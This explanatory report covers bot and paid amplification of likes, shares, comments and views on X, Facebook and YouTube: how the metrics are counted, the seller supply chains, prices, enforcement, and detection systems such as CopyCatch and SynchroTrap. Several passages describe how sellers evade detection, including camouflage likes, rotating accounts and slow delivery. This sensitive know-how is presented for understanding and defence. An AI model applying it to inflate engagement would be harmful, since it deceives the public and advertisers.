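# Bot amplification of likes, comments and shares on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube: what platform reports and independent studies have shown

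## What engagement numbers count, and when they are fake

Engagement metrics are the public counts of likes, comments, shares and views that social media platforms show beside most posts. Bot amplification means raising these counts with software-run accounts so that a post looks more popular than it is. Businesses that sell likes also pay people to click, use stolen accounts, and organise users who trade likes with each other. Academics, journalists and the platforms themselves have tried for more than a decade to measure how much of this happens on Twitter (X since July 2023), Facebook and YouTube. Their estimates range from under 1% to about half, and much of the gap arises because they measure different things.

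Fake engagement, in the broad sense, is engagement produced to raise a count rather than out of interest in the post. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2016), a paper on comment spam by researchers at Google and Cornell University, defines it in nearly the same way, as activity that does not reflect the user's genuine interest. Fake engagement is hard to measure mostly because this definition depends on motive, which nobody can observe directly.

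### What each number records

A like is one account's click of approval. Facebook adds other reactions, such as love and anger, to the same total. A comment (a reply on X, formerly Twitter) is text under the post. A share passes the post on to the sharer's own friends or followers; X calls this a repost, formerly a retweet. On YouTube, sharing means sending a link to a video elsewhere, and YouTube doesn't publicly show how many times a video has been shared.

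An account can have only one like on a post at a time, so a thousand likes require a thousand accounts. Comments and views have no such limit. According to X's *About view counts*, X counts a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post anywhere on the service, and another if the same person sees it again on a phone. Authors' views of their own posts also count.

Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame of playback in every format (YouTube, 2026), so a user who hovers over a thumbnail until the video starts to play adds a view. It had already adopted a similar rule for Shorts, its short videos, on 31 March 2025. The older, stricter measure continues as the "engaged view", which requires the viewer to click or to stay past the first few seconds. YouTube has never published how many seconds. The trade news site PPC Land traces the often-quoted 30-second figure to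 YouTube's advertising rules. View totals from before and after August 2026 are therefore not comparable, and a view is now weaker evidence that anyone was interested.

The displayed number also leaves out engagement that the platform has rejected. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, YouTube checks views, likes, dislikes and subscriptions for signs that they came from humans, and may freeze or lower a count during the check. It discards some playbacks, such as those from one video playing in several windows at once.

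### Why the counts matter

Platforms use popularity to decide what to show next. Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues explain in *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) that Twitter's feed ranking gave priority to tweets and users with many likes, which made likes an obvious target for anyone who wanted reach. Meta, which owns Facebook, reduces the distribution of posts from people or Pages that artificially boost views or engagement.

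It is harder to establish whether fake counts win extra human attention. *Fake views removal and popularity on YouTube* (Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues, 2024) tracked 270,133 videos from 1,064 French news and politics channels, hour by hour, for the first week after publication. Users cannot unwatch a video, so a falling total meant that YouTube had removed views. YouTube usually removed them late. Only about 10% of the removals came before a video had collected 80% of its real views, and 54% came after it had stopped collecting views. Videos that YouTube corrected mostly after the fourth day ended up about three times as popular as videos it corrected earlier. Fake views may have pushed these videos into the recommendations before YouTube caught them, or popular videos may attract more fake views and attract them for longer. Castaldo and colleagues could not separate the two explanations,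 because YouTube does not release the times at which fake views arrive, and they call their result tentative.

Money is the other motive, but a higher public count does not always bring more of it. YouTube pays creators for engaged views, so a bot that triggers only the first frame raises the public count but earns nothing. According to YouTube's published counting rules, a Shorts advertisement adds to the public count as soon as it starts, but YouTube bills the advertiser only if the viewer clicks it or watches ten seconds. Advertising a video is therefore a legitimate way to buy public views from YouTube. In July 2025, Meta said it had cut the reach of Facebook accounts it caught at spam or fake engagement so that they could not earn from their posts, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta to crackdown on ‘unoriginal’ content*.

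Large numbers also make an impression on people. When YouTube began auditing view counts periodically, it said one reason was that inflated counts mislead fans about a video's popularity.

### Bots, paid people, hijacked accounts and exchanges

A bot is an account whose actions software carries out. An inauthentic account is one that misrepresents who runs it or why. Some accounts are both, but many are only one. X allows bots that post weather alerts and, on certain conditions, apps that automatically repost from a curated list. Its developer rules are stricter about likes. An outside app may offer a like button for a person to tap, but may not like every post that contains a given hashtag. YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* bans any use of automatic systems to raise views, likes or comments. Meta's *Spam* rule covers posting, sharing or engaging at very high frequencies, whether a person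 or a program does it. Meta's *Account Integrity* rule also allows the company to question the owner of an account that scripts created or operate outside authorised routes.

Accounts run by people can also be inauthentic, and the platforms' rules on this differ a good deal. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* limits each person to one Facebook account under the name they use in everyday life, so a second account or a profile for a pet breaks the rule. X lets one person run up to ten accounts if they serve different purposes and do not boost the same posts. A researcher who applied Facebook's standard to X would count many permitted accounts as fake.

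Engagement from paid people is the hardest kind to detect by looking for software, because the accounts may be real and a person makes each click. All three companies forbid it. X's *Authenticity* policy (2025) bans paying others to inflate any metric. Meta bans selling, buying or exchanging likes, shares, views and follows, and treats a cash giveaway for people who like a Page as the same offence. YouTube regards engagement as illegitimate when its sole purpose is financial gain, and holds creators responsible for what a promoter they hire does on their behalf. Many of the businesses that sell engagement work through web shops called panels.

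A hijacked account belongs to a real person who may not know that it is liking anything. Some owners lost their password to malware, and others gave their login to an outside app. X prohibits unauthorised access, and Meta may ask for information to establish who owns a compromised account. YouTube's engagement policies do not mention hijacking, but YouTube counts engagement as legitimate only when a human user's primary intent is to interact with the content, so clicks from a hijacked account do not qualify. YouTube also bans serving videos to people who do not realise they are watching them.

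In an exchange scheme, ordinary users agree to like, follow or retweet one another. X and Meta both ban exchanging engagement, and YouTube's *Spam Policy* lists "sub-for-sub", where two channels agree to subscribe to each other, as an example of manipulation. But YouTube lets creators ask viewers for likes, X permits people to coordinate authentically in support of a cause, and Meta permits cross-promotion that does not depend on payment to a third party. In the data, a fan club that organises an evening of liking can look identical to an exchange scheme.

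The content of engagement often doesn't show whether it is fake. Li and colleagues found fake YouTube comments that consisted of a word such as "cool" or "oh". Investigators therefore rely on behaviour that seems unlikely to happen by chance, above all lockstep behaviour, in which many accounts act on the same targets at nearly the same times.

Meta bans buying likes under its spam rule, so its reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for sophisticated networks built on false identities, are probably the wrong place to look for purchased likes. Earlier versions of its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy listed "inauthentic engagement", meaning a network of inauthentic accounts that delivers large amounts of fake engagement. The current version drops that item, along with the clause about deceiving users about how popular content is, and focuses on false identity and evading enforcement.

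### Three different percentages

A claim that some percentage of a platform is fake can refer to three quantities. The account share is the proportion of accounts that are fake. The activity share is the proportion of all likes, comments, shares or views in some period that comes from fake accounts. The post share is the proportion of one post's count that is fake. These shares can differ greatly on the same platform on the same day.

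Suppose a small platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are bots, so the account share is 5%. If each of the 950 humans acts twice in a day and each bot acts 38 times, the two groups each produce 1,900 actions, and the activity share is 50%. If 45 of the bots and five humans like a particular post, its post share is 90%. Those 45 likes are little more than 2% of the bots' actions that day, so the same bots could have done this to about 40 other posts, while most posts on the platform received no bot likes.

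The step from accounts to activity follows a simple formula. If *b* is the account share and a bot is *k* times as active as a human, then

activity share = *bk* / (*bk* + 1 − *b*).

In the example, *b* is 0.05 and *k* is 19, so the activity share is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95), or one half. If bots were no more active than people, the activity share would be 5%. If only 1% of accounts were bots, each would have to be 99 times as active as a human to produce half of the activity. The post share can't be calculated this way because it depends on which posts the bots target. For any one metric, the activity share is the average of all the post shares, weighted by each post's count, so it can be tiny even when a few post shares are close to 100%.

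YouTube removed 0.5% of all views in the French sample studied by Castaldo and colleagues. On the 20 most popular channels, mostly television stations, newspapers and radio stations, the share was between 0.1% and 0.17%. Among the most heavily corrected channels, removals reached 40% of real views. These figures count only the fake views YouTube caught, so the true share is unknown and may be higher.

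Paid people and hijacked accounts further weaken the link between the share of accounts that are fake and the share of likes that are fake. A post can get 90% of its likes from them on a platform with no fake accounts. Conversely, a fake account that sits idle or only inflates follower counts raises the share of fake accounts without adding likes to any post.

The share of accounts that are fake, which researchers call prevalence, depends on the denominator. Facebook long used monthly active users (MAU), and Meta now reports daily active people (DAP) across all its apps. Twitter used monetizable daily active users (mDAU), the daily users to whom it could show advertisements. Removals, the number of fake accounts a company takes down in a quarter, are little evidence by themselves of how many remain. Outside researchers usually estimate prevalence with a classifier, a program that gives each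 account a bot score based on how closely it resembles known bots. Accounts that score above a chosen threshold are counted as bots, and a human account counted this way is a false positive.

### What outsiders can see

Computing a post share requires knowing which accounts produced the count. On Facebook, a signed-in reader can see who reacted to a public post and read its comments, but sees only the shares that the sharers' privacy settings allow. YouTube shows the channel name beside every comment but not who liked or watched a video. Its API, the interface through which outside software requests data, returns the current view total but not its history or the number of views removed, so Castaldo and colleagues had to query it every hour for 17 months.

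X still shows the public who replied to a post and who reposted it. Until June 2024 it also showed who liked it. X then made likes private, and its engineering team said this was to protect users' privacy, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *X moves to hide post likes to 'protect your privacy'* (2024). The total is still visible, but only the post's author can see who liked it (Fortune, 2024). Researchers can therefore examine fake likes account by account essentially only on their own posts. In a test purchase, they buy engagement for those posts and record what arrives and what the platform later removes.

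Likes were hard to study even before 2024, because Twitter limited how many its API would return. Torres-Lugo and colleagues instead used a paid data stream that Twitter ran so that companies storing tweets could delete their copies. Each time a like was removed, the stream recorded the account, the tweet and the time. Over 30 days in the spring of 2021, they looked for accounts that had unliked the same tweet at least five times before its author deleted it, and kept only clusters of ten or more connected accounts. They found 1,884 accounts that liked and unliked tweets in groups, apparently to influence the ranking system. They suspected that a study of all unlikes, not just those on deleted tweets, would find many more.

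That kind of work became much more expensive in 2023, when the company ended free access to its API with little warning and introduced paid tiers, as the news story *X pulls the ability to like and follow from its developer API's free tier* recounts. It later restored some free use. In April 2026, X replaced its standard flat rates of $200 and $5,000 with charges for each use, according to Duong (2026) in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. X's terms of service bar collecting the data without the API. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Pingen (2025) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the fine had three grounds: the obstacles X had created for researchers, its paid blue checkmark and its advertising archive.

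## How fake engagement is produced and sold

Platforms hide many of the accounts behind a like count, but sellers of fake likes advertise openly, so researchers can study the trade. *Fake Likes, Real Risks*, a talk at the hack.lu security conference in Luxembourg, covered 881 web shops that target buyers in the EU and reported major gaps between what they promise and what they deliver. Other sellers use the messaging service Telegram. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels there, examined 68 that advertise likes, follows or comments and found that 39 had posted pictures as proof that the service works.

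Most buyers of fake engagement seem to have commercial rather than political aims. The Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a NATO-accredited research body, has bought engagement for its own test posts since 2019 and examined what else the accounts supplying it had promoted. In its first report, it judged over 90% of other buyers' purchases to be commercial, though it also found 721 political pages among the beneficiaries.

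### The path of an order

Shops that sell Facebook likes often produce none themselves. They buy from a panel, a wholesale site that sells engagement in bulk to other sellers. Paquet-Clouston and Bilodeau (2018), in *Uncovering the wholesale industry of social media fraud*, searched for panels in five languages and found 343 that worked. Many looked alike, and 226 shared one internet address, where a software company hosted ready-made panels for its clients. Anyone with a domain name could become a wholesaler for $50 to $200 a month. The researchers eventually counted about 1,500 panels and five companies that sold the software.

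The software can also forward an order to another panel automatically, so the firm's 1,000 likes may pass through several resellers before anyone produces them. For *An analysis of fake social media engagement services* (2022), Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues collected the listings of 58 panels every day from March to August 2020. Some panels had copied another's product descriptions, sometimes including the spelling mistakes, and changed only the price. The listings covered 294 services on 59 platforms, and customers could often choose the delivery speed and the country and gender of the fake accounts. Most of the 343 panels from 2018 had closed before this study began or went down within its first weeks.

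Resellers often don't know who produces the engagement they sell. Paquet-Clouston and Bilodeau read forum threads in which panel owners asked for the main supplier and ended up with a cheaper panel. The two researchers could not trace an order to a producer either.

Filling an order for 1,000 likes takes at least 1,000 accounts. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and separate businesses rent out numbers that can receive the code. These businesses run SIM farms, racks of equipment holding thousands of SIM cards. One card can be used to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the businesses recover the cost of a card by selling verifications for popular services such as Facebook, then profit from the rest.

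Operators first "farm" a new account, because one that immediately likes hundreds of posts attracts attention. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024), published by the Riga centre, describes a period in which the account likes posts, adds friends and joins discussions until it resembles an ordinary user's. According to the report, Ukraine has dismantled more than 80 bot farms, with around 10 million accounts, since the full-scale Russian invasion. These totals appear to come from the Ukrainian authorities, and a member of Ukraine's security service contributed to the report.

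Fake likes can come from software, paid workers or other people's accounts. The main difficulty with software is that thousands of accounts on one connection look suspicious. Linux/Moose, a malicious program, solved this by spreading to home routers and similar devices and sending its traffic through them. Each fake account always connected through the same infected device, so it looked like one person at one address. Paquet-Clouston and Bilodeau studied the program by letting it infect ten of their own machines. Of the encrypted web requests they examined, 86% went to Instagram, so the case is better evidence of the method than of activity on Facebook or Twitter.

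Paid workers don't need this kind of disguise. Some sellers send orders to click farms, where large groups of low-paid people click by hand. Others hire workers through sites that offer small online tasks. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) followed one of these sites, Microworkers.com, for a year from February 2016. Its researcher sorted all 7,426 campaigns observed there by hand to identify the schemes marketers used to buy votes, likes and similar signals.

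### Members who lend their accounts

Members of a collusion network let it use their accounts to like other people's posts, and in return they receive likes from other members' accounts. The network therefore doesn't need fake accounts or paid workers. The accounts are hard to detect because they belong to real people who also use them normally.

*Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* (Farooqi et al., 2017) describes how collusion networks used their members' accounts to produce fake likes on Facebook. When a user connects an outside app, Facebook issues an access token, a string of characters that lets the app act for the user without knowing the password. Some tokens lasted about two months. The networks could not have passed Facebook's review with an app of their own, so they told members to connect a well-known one, such as an app from the phone maker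 HTC with about a million daily users, and hand over the token. With a large pool of tokens, a network could produce hundreds of likes within a minute. The networks earned money from advertisements on their websites and from paid plans. Farooqi and colleagues tested the 100 most popular Facebook apps and found that 55 were open to the same abuse.

To measure the networks, the researchers created 22 Facebook accounts and had each join a different one. From November 2015 to February 2016, these accounts published more than 11,000 posts, requested likes for them and received over 2.7 million. The likes came from 295,000 distinct accounts in the largest network, hublaa.me, and 834 in the smallest. Some people belonged to several networks, and counting each account once gave a total of 1,008,021. This is a minimum, since the networks drew accounts at random from their pools and some limited daily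 requests. The count covers three months and doesn't show what share of Facebook's likes came from these networks.

Farooqi and colleagues then began working with Facebook in August 2016 to shut the networks down. Facebook did not want to suspend the exploited apps because millions of people used them legitimately. Instead, it tried narrower measures one after another, while the researchers tracked how many likes each request still brought.

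- *Lower limits on each token.* Facebook cut the number of actions a token could perform by more than a factor of ten. Likes from official-liker.net, the second-largest network, fell from over 400 per request to under 200, and began to recover after about a week. Hublaa.me did not change, probably because it had so many tokens that it rarely needed to reuse one.
- *Cancelling tokens.* Facebook invalidated the tokens that the test accounts had exposed, first half of them and later all new ones every day. Likes dropped each time, but new and returning members kept supplying fresh tokens. Official-liker.net still delivered between 110 and 192 likes per request.
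- *Looking for accounts that act together.* A program that searches for lockstep behaviour had no major effect. The networks used different accounts for different posts, and 76% of the hublaa.me accounts had liked no more than one of the test posts.
- *Limits on internet addresses.* Official-liker.net sent most of its requests from a few addresses and stopped working as soon as Facebook limited likes per address. Hublaa.me used more than 6,000, but all of them belonged to two hosting networks. Its likes ceased once Facebook blocked requests from those two networks for the exploited apps.

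The successful measure targeted the networks' few servers and left the million accounts alone. It worked for at least six months. Farooqi and colleagues expected that networks could get around it by sending requests through many more addresses, such as those of devices infected with malware like Linux/Moose. In 2018 Facebook limited what networks could do with tokens by withdrawing the permission that had let outside apps publish in a user's name. Members can also exchange likes without tokens, by liking each other's posts by hand.

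### Retweet accounts from the black market

The accounts behind bought retweets look rather different from the usual picture of a bot. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2022) built on an experiment in which the computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck set up a Twitter account with no followers, posted dull tweets that nobody would retweet by choice, and bought 100 retweets for each. Three and a half years later, 862 of the accounts that had retweeted 18 of these tweets still existed. The study added 5,332 accounts that had retweeted other tweets by the same customers and that Twitter had suspended.

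The two groups had different origins. About 70% of the suspended accounts (3,750) dated from 18 to 21 October 2013, and most of the group then lay idle until 2015. The surviving 862 were probably real people's accounts that a seller had hijacked. Most dated from 2009 to 2013 and retweeted heavily from March to August 2017, after which almost all went quiet within a day or so. Thirty-three of the owners tweeted that they had been hacked, and one complained of being unable to get rid of the retweets. Accounts worked as retweet bots for between six months and two and a half years, depending on the group. A researcher who looks at an account outside that period will see an ordinary user or an abandoned profile.

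Elmas and colleagues compared the 862 retweet bots with 27,622 accounts that earlier studies had labelled human. The bots posted less than the humans, averaging about 6,200 posts over their lifetimes against 24,600, and 40 posts on their busiest day against 60. Some 16% of the bots had ever posted more than 50 times in a day, compared with 42% of the humans. The bots were also less likely to retweet within a minute of the original tweet, doing so for 1.25% of their retweets, compared with 4% for humans. Of the suspended accounts, 57% had more followers than accounts they followed, although researchers often assume the reverse of bots.

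The bots could be identified by their high proportion of retweets, which made up 91% of their posts and 34% of the humans'. The timing of retweets on a single post was an even clearer sign. Retweets of a promoted tweet arrived an average of 3.4 seconds apart, compared with 1,469 seconds (about 24 minutes) for tweets that humans had retweeted a similar number of times.

These accounts came from a handful of sellers in 2017, and other sellers may run theirs differently. The human accounts are also less certain to be human than the bots are to be bots, because nobody bought or verified the human accounts. Some came from collections about elections and share prices, subjects that attract manipulation, and a few bots may remain among them. Any remaining bots would make the true differences larger than measured in some cases and smaller in others, but would hardly affect the timing result because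 that gap is so wide.

### What it costs

Accounts are the cheapest part of the chain. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of a text-message verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The team identified 17 sellers and computes the index from four at a time, chosen from the ten with the most traffic. Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost on average $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X.

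These are list prices, and verification does not always work. When the team tried to open American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. The first supplier did worse largely because it used virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, rather than physical SIM cards. If it charges for failed attempts, an account verified with its numbers would cost nearly five times the listed price.

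The researchers also used the index to look for demand from political campaigns. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp show a user's phone number, so a campaign needs local numbers there, but it can use Facebook accounts from any country. Facebook prices could therefore stay flat even if campaigns were buying accounts.

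*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the Riga centre's latest report, found that ready-made accounts sold in 2025 for an average of 8.6 euro cents on Facebook, 6.7 on YouTube and 1.3 on X. The X accounts cost less than the average verification that X requires, probably because wholesalers verify in the cheapest countries, though they may also be clearing old stock or selling one account several times. Accounts ready to run advertisements cost far more, at €12.93 for YouTube and €1.44 for Facebook, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*.

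The centre tracks the price of fake engagement using a fixed basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. Facebook's basket has become cheaper for several years running, while X became the most expensive platform in 2025. The privacy-software company Surfshark has also collected the prices that web shops advertise, which it published in *Fake engagement* (August 2026). *Cost of fake engagement on social media isn't the issue* (Davison, 2026) lists Surfshark's figures by platform.

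| | Facebook | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fake account, 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) | €0.086 | €0.013 | €0.067 |
| Basket, autumn 2025 (PPC Land) | €2.73 | €12.08 | €12.05 |
| 1,000 shares, August 2026 (Davison) | $37 | $27 | $17 |
| 1,000 followers, August 2026 (Davison) | $14–20 | $14–20 | $78 |
| 1,000 comments, August 2026 (Davison) | $287 | no figure | $93 |

Surfshark's prices are much higher than those the Riga centre paid. At Surfshark's average, 100 Facebook comments would cost about $29, yet the centre's entire Facebook basket, which includes 100 comments, came to €2.73. Surfshark's lowest price for views on any platform was $1.40 per 1,000, on TikTok, while the centre bought 156,000 views on X for €10, or roughly €0.06 per 1,000. Surfshark recorded retail shops' asking prices, whereas the centre buys from cheaper suppliers, some of them wholesale, so a price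 for 1,000 likes means little unless the seller is named. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues had already found large price differences for the same service in 2020 and suspected that sellers do not know what their product is worth.

In both sources, views are the cheapest and comments the most expensive. Comments take more work because each needs its own text, and Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk point out that they express opinions as well as adding to a total. Surfshark's security chief gives another reason, which is that a comment disappears when the platform removes the account that wrote it, while a view stays in the count. Prices also reflect how much of an order the platform lets through and how much it later removes, and both vary a great deal between platforms.

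### What sellers earn

Sellers usually take cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record of payments but often hides who received them. For the 2026 report, the Financial Intelligence Unit of Latvia, the state office that analyses suspicious payments, tried to trace the payments for ten purchases worth about $230 in total. Six went into services that pool many customers' money, and the analysts could trace them no further. The other four went to addresses that the analysts could link to particular sellers. These addresses had received about $433,000 in total.

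| Seller (the report's label) | Period | Payments | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU1 | Sept 2023 – Oct 2025 | 681 | $265,261 |
| UK2 | July 2023 – Oct 2025 | 1,307 | $123,714 |
| US1 | April 2023 – Oct 2025 | 42 | $36,152 |
| UK1 | Jan – Oct 2025 | 77 | $7,808 |

The labels do not establish where a seller is, although the analysts placed RU1 in Russia on expert advice. RU1's receipts were very high in 2024 and fell sharply after that year's elections. Each seller's sum covers only one address, and sellers can create new addresses at will, so their total income may be much higher. However, the analysts linked two of the four addresses, RU1 and US1, to their sellers only from the pattern of payments. RU1's money came mostly from a payment service, at an average of about $390 a time. Many of its 681 payments may therefore each combine several orders, so the number of customers cannot be worked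 out from them.

*Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace* (2015) examined a marketplace where Twitter services had earned about $135,000 and YouTube services about $98,000. One seller there offered a million Twitter followers for $849.

Large estimates of this trade's value tend to rely on asking prices. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) collected 25,404 offers on the marketplace Fameswap to sell social media accounts with their audiences. The owners asked for $366.7 million, including $160.4 million for 4,641 YouTube channels. The researchers could confirm sale amounts for 1,590 transactions, which came to $1.16 million. Many deals are private, so the real total is higher, but it is probably far below the asking total.

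### Devumi and the law

Most sellers stay anonymous, but in January 2018 The New York Times published an investigation of Devumi, an American company that sold followers, likes and views through ordinary-looking websites. The newspaper reported that Devumi had supplied about 200 million Twitter followers from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts, which it sold many times over. At least 55,000 of the accounts copied the names, pictures or other details of real users. New York's attorney general opened an investigation into this apparent identity theft the same month, and Devumi settled with the state in January 2019. Paquet-Clouston and Bilodeau place Devumi at the customer-facing end of the supply chain, with panels and producers behind it.

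The federal case against Devumi followed in October 2019. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, counted more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers, over 32,000 for YouTube views and over 4,000 for YouTube subscribers. No American rule dealt specifically with fake followers at the time, so the FTC used its general power against deceptive business practices and argued that Devumi had given its customers the means to deceive others. The settlement barred the owner, German Calas, from selling social media influence and imposed a $2.5 million judgment, most of which the FTC suspended once he paid $250,000.

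In August 2024 the FTC adopted a regulation on fake reviews that also prohibits selling or buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or views that come from bots or hijacked accounts. It took effect that October, and each violation can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. The prohibition applies only if the seller or buyer knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and only if the indicators serve to misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. It may not cover a campaign that buys retweets for a political message, and in practice it may not reach a seller in a country where the FTC has no power to collect penalties.

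Other governments have targeted the phone numbers used to register accounts. In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. That October, police in Austria, Estonia and Latvia, working with the EU police agency Europol, seized about 40,000 active SIM cards and closed a service that rented out numbers. Europol said customers had used it to open more than 49 million online accounts. Russia has banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties, and according to the University of Cambridge, the sellers in its index stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025. Those based in Russia still sell numbers from other countries.

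## How fake engagement is detected

Platforms detect fake engagement partly by searching for lockstep behaviour, which sellers find hard to avoid. Someone who sells likes to hundreds of customers reuses accounts, so those accounts end up liking the same long list of otherwise unrelated Pages or posts.

Sellers could hide this by using fresh accounts for each order, but that costs too much. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) point out in *CopyCatch* that Facebook already blocked much of the phishing and malware that sellers use to hijack accounts, and ran other programs to find fake ones, so a working account was worth using many times. Recent prices also suggest that replacing accounts is expensive, since 100 ready-made Facebook accounts cost about three times as much as the Riga centre's whole basket of engagement.

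Accounts used for fake engagement also tend to act at the same time. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) explain that customers want a certain number of likes by a deadline, and that sellers use rented machines, which cost money, or infected ones, which may go offline at any moment, so they fill orders in bursts.

### CopyCatch

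By 2013 Facebook was running CopyCatch, a program that searched for such groups. It used only records of who liked which Page (the public profile of a business, musician or other organisation) and when. These records form a graph connecting users to Pages, with a timestamped line for each like.

CopyCatch treats a group as suspicious if it contains at least *n* users and *m* Pages, and all the users liked each Page within a fixed-length time window. Each Page has its own window, so a group that likes one Page on Monday and another three weeks later still counts if its likes arrive together both times. Pausing between orders therefore doesn't help a seller avoid detection. In practice, a user only has to match a set proportion of the Pages.

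Finding every such group exactly is NP-hard, which means that the time needed can grow explosively with the size of the graph. CopyCatch therefore searches approximately:

1. It picks likes at random as starting points.
2. For each one, it gathers users who liked the same Page at about the same time. Most of them are innocent at this stage.
3. It looks for other Pages that many of these users also liked close together, and adds them until the group has *m* Pages.
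4. It drops users who match too few of the Pages, adjusts the time windows to fit the users who remain, replaces weak Pages with better ones, and repeats.

Innocent users drop out because they have little in common beyond the first Page.

Beutel and colleagues illustrate the effect with limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week. Facebook keeps the real limits secret. A seller with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on four Pages. From the fifth Page on, each Page could receive fewer than 20 likes a week without risking detection, so a customer who ordered 1,000 likes would wait about a year. A cleverer seller would vary the combinations of accounts so that no 20 of them ever liked the same five Pages. Working out how many likes this could yield is a version of a problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which mathematicians had not solved in general when the paper appeared.

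To check the results, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013 and concluded that all had produced likes by deceit. Malicious browser extensions were behind 13 groups, fake accounts behind five, and malware, stolen passwords or tricks played on users behind the other four. The accounts in 17 groups therefore seem to have belonged to real people. Facebook removed some of these accounts' recent likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month. It also reported a general fall in fraudulent Page likes over the first three months, but did not say how many there were.

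A sample of 22 with no false positives is encouraging but small, and it doesn't show what the program missed. To test that, Beutel and colleagues planted 20 attacks of known size in artificial data. One run found nearly all the attackers when the attacks were large, but did much worse with attacks of 50 users and 25 Pages, the smallest size it was set to look for. By design, the program cannot detect smaller attacks, accounts that a seller uses for only a few orders, or likes that a seller delivers slowly enough.

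### SynchroTrap and the similarity of two accounts

CopyCatch relies on each user being able to like a Page only once. People log in and upload photos many times, so Facebook needed a different method for those actions. SynchroTrap, which Cao and colleagues built with Facebook, starts by comparing accounts in pairs.

The program records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object can be the target, such as a Page, or the internet address from which the action came. Two actions match if they have the same object and took place within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions they took between them, a measure known as the Jaccard similarity:

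similarity = matches / (actions of A + actions of B − matches).

If two accounts each like 20 Pages in a week, and 16 of those are the same Pages, with the two accounts liking each one within an hour of each other, their similarity is 16 / (20 + 20 − 16) = 16/24, or 0.67. Scores range from 0 for no matches to 1 when everything matches.

A value of 0.67 hardly ever occurs by chance. Even if two people liked the same 20 Pages in a week, each at random times, they would like any given Page within an hour of each other only about 1.2% of the time. On average, they would match on about a quarter of one Page, compared with 16 here.

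If a music festival publishes a list of its 20 performers, thousands of real fans may work through their Pages on the same evening, and many pairs of them will look like a seller's accounts. A person reviewing the group would see that the Pages belong together, whereas a seller's customers usually have no connection. The program doesn't make this distinction, but it lowers the risk of flagging real fans by comparing accounts over a longer period, such as a week, and by ignoring small groups.

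After scoring pairs of accounts for similarity, SynchroTrap links the pairs that score above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Two dissimilar accounts can therefore share a cluster if a chain of similar accounts joins them. Facebook's security team kept only clusters of more than 200 accounts, because it had found that almost all the accounts in these were malicious. It cancelled only the actions that matched those of other accounts in the cluster, so that owners of hijacked accounts could keep most of their genuine likes.

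Cao and colleagues report results for August 2013, when SynchroTrap covered five kinds of action on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of the flagged accounts, and precision is the share they confirmed as malicious.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Malicious actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 357 million | 99.0% |
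| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 65 million | 99.7% |
| Facebook app installations | 74 | 164,000 | 4 million | 100% |
| Facebook photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 48 million | 100% |
| Facebook logins | 321 | 564,000 | 29 million | 100% |

The 730,000 accounts that SynchroTrap caught inflating Page likes averaged about 490 malicious likes each in the month. Facebook's other systems had missed 555,000 of them, or about three quarters. A detection system can therefore have high precision, meaning that nearly all the accounts it catches are malicious, and still miss most fake engagement. Nobody knew how many accounts SynchroTrap itself missed.

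Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a seller can evade SynchroTrap by spreading the work over more time, more targets or more internet addresses, though this raises costs and slows delivery. SynchroTrap may also miss short, intense bursts of activity, which Facebook left to other systems. Large collusion networks can avoid detection by rotating their members.

Unrelated activity also lowers the score. If each of the two accounts in the example liked another 40 Pages that the other did not, their similarity would fall from 0.67 to 16/104, or 0.15. The real owners of hijacked accounts add such likes through normal use, and sellers can add them deliberately as camouflage. CopyCatch is less vulnerable because it ignores likes outside the suspicious set of Pages. Hooi, Shin and colleagues designed the program FRAUDAR to resist this tactic and described it in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the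 Face of Camouflage*. They ran it on 1.47 billion follower connections on Twitter, and it found a densely connected group of more than 4,000 accounts. Most of these had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

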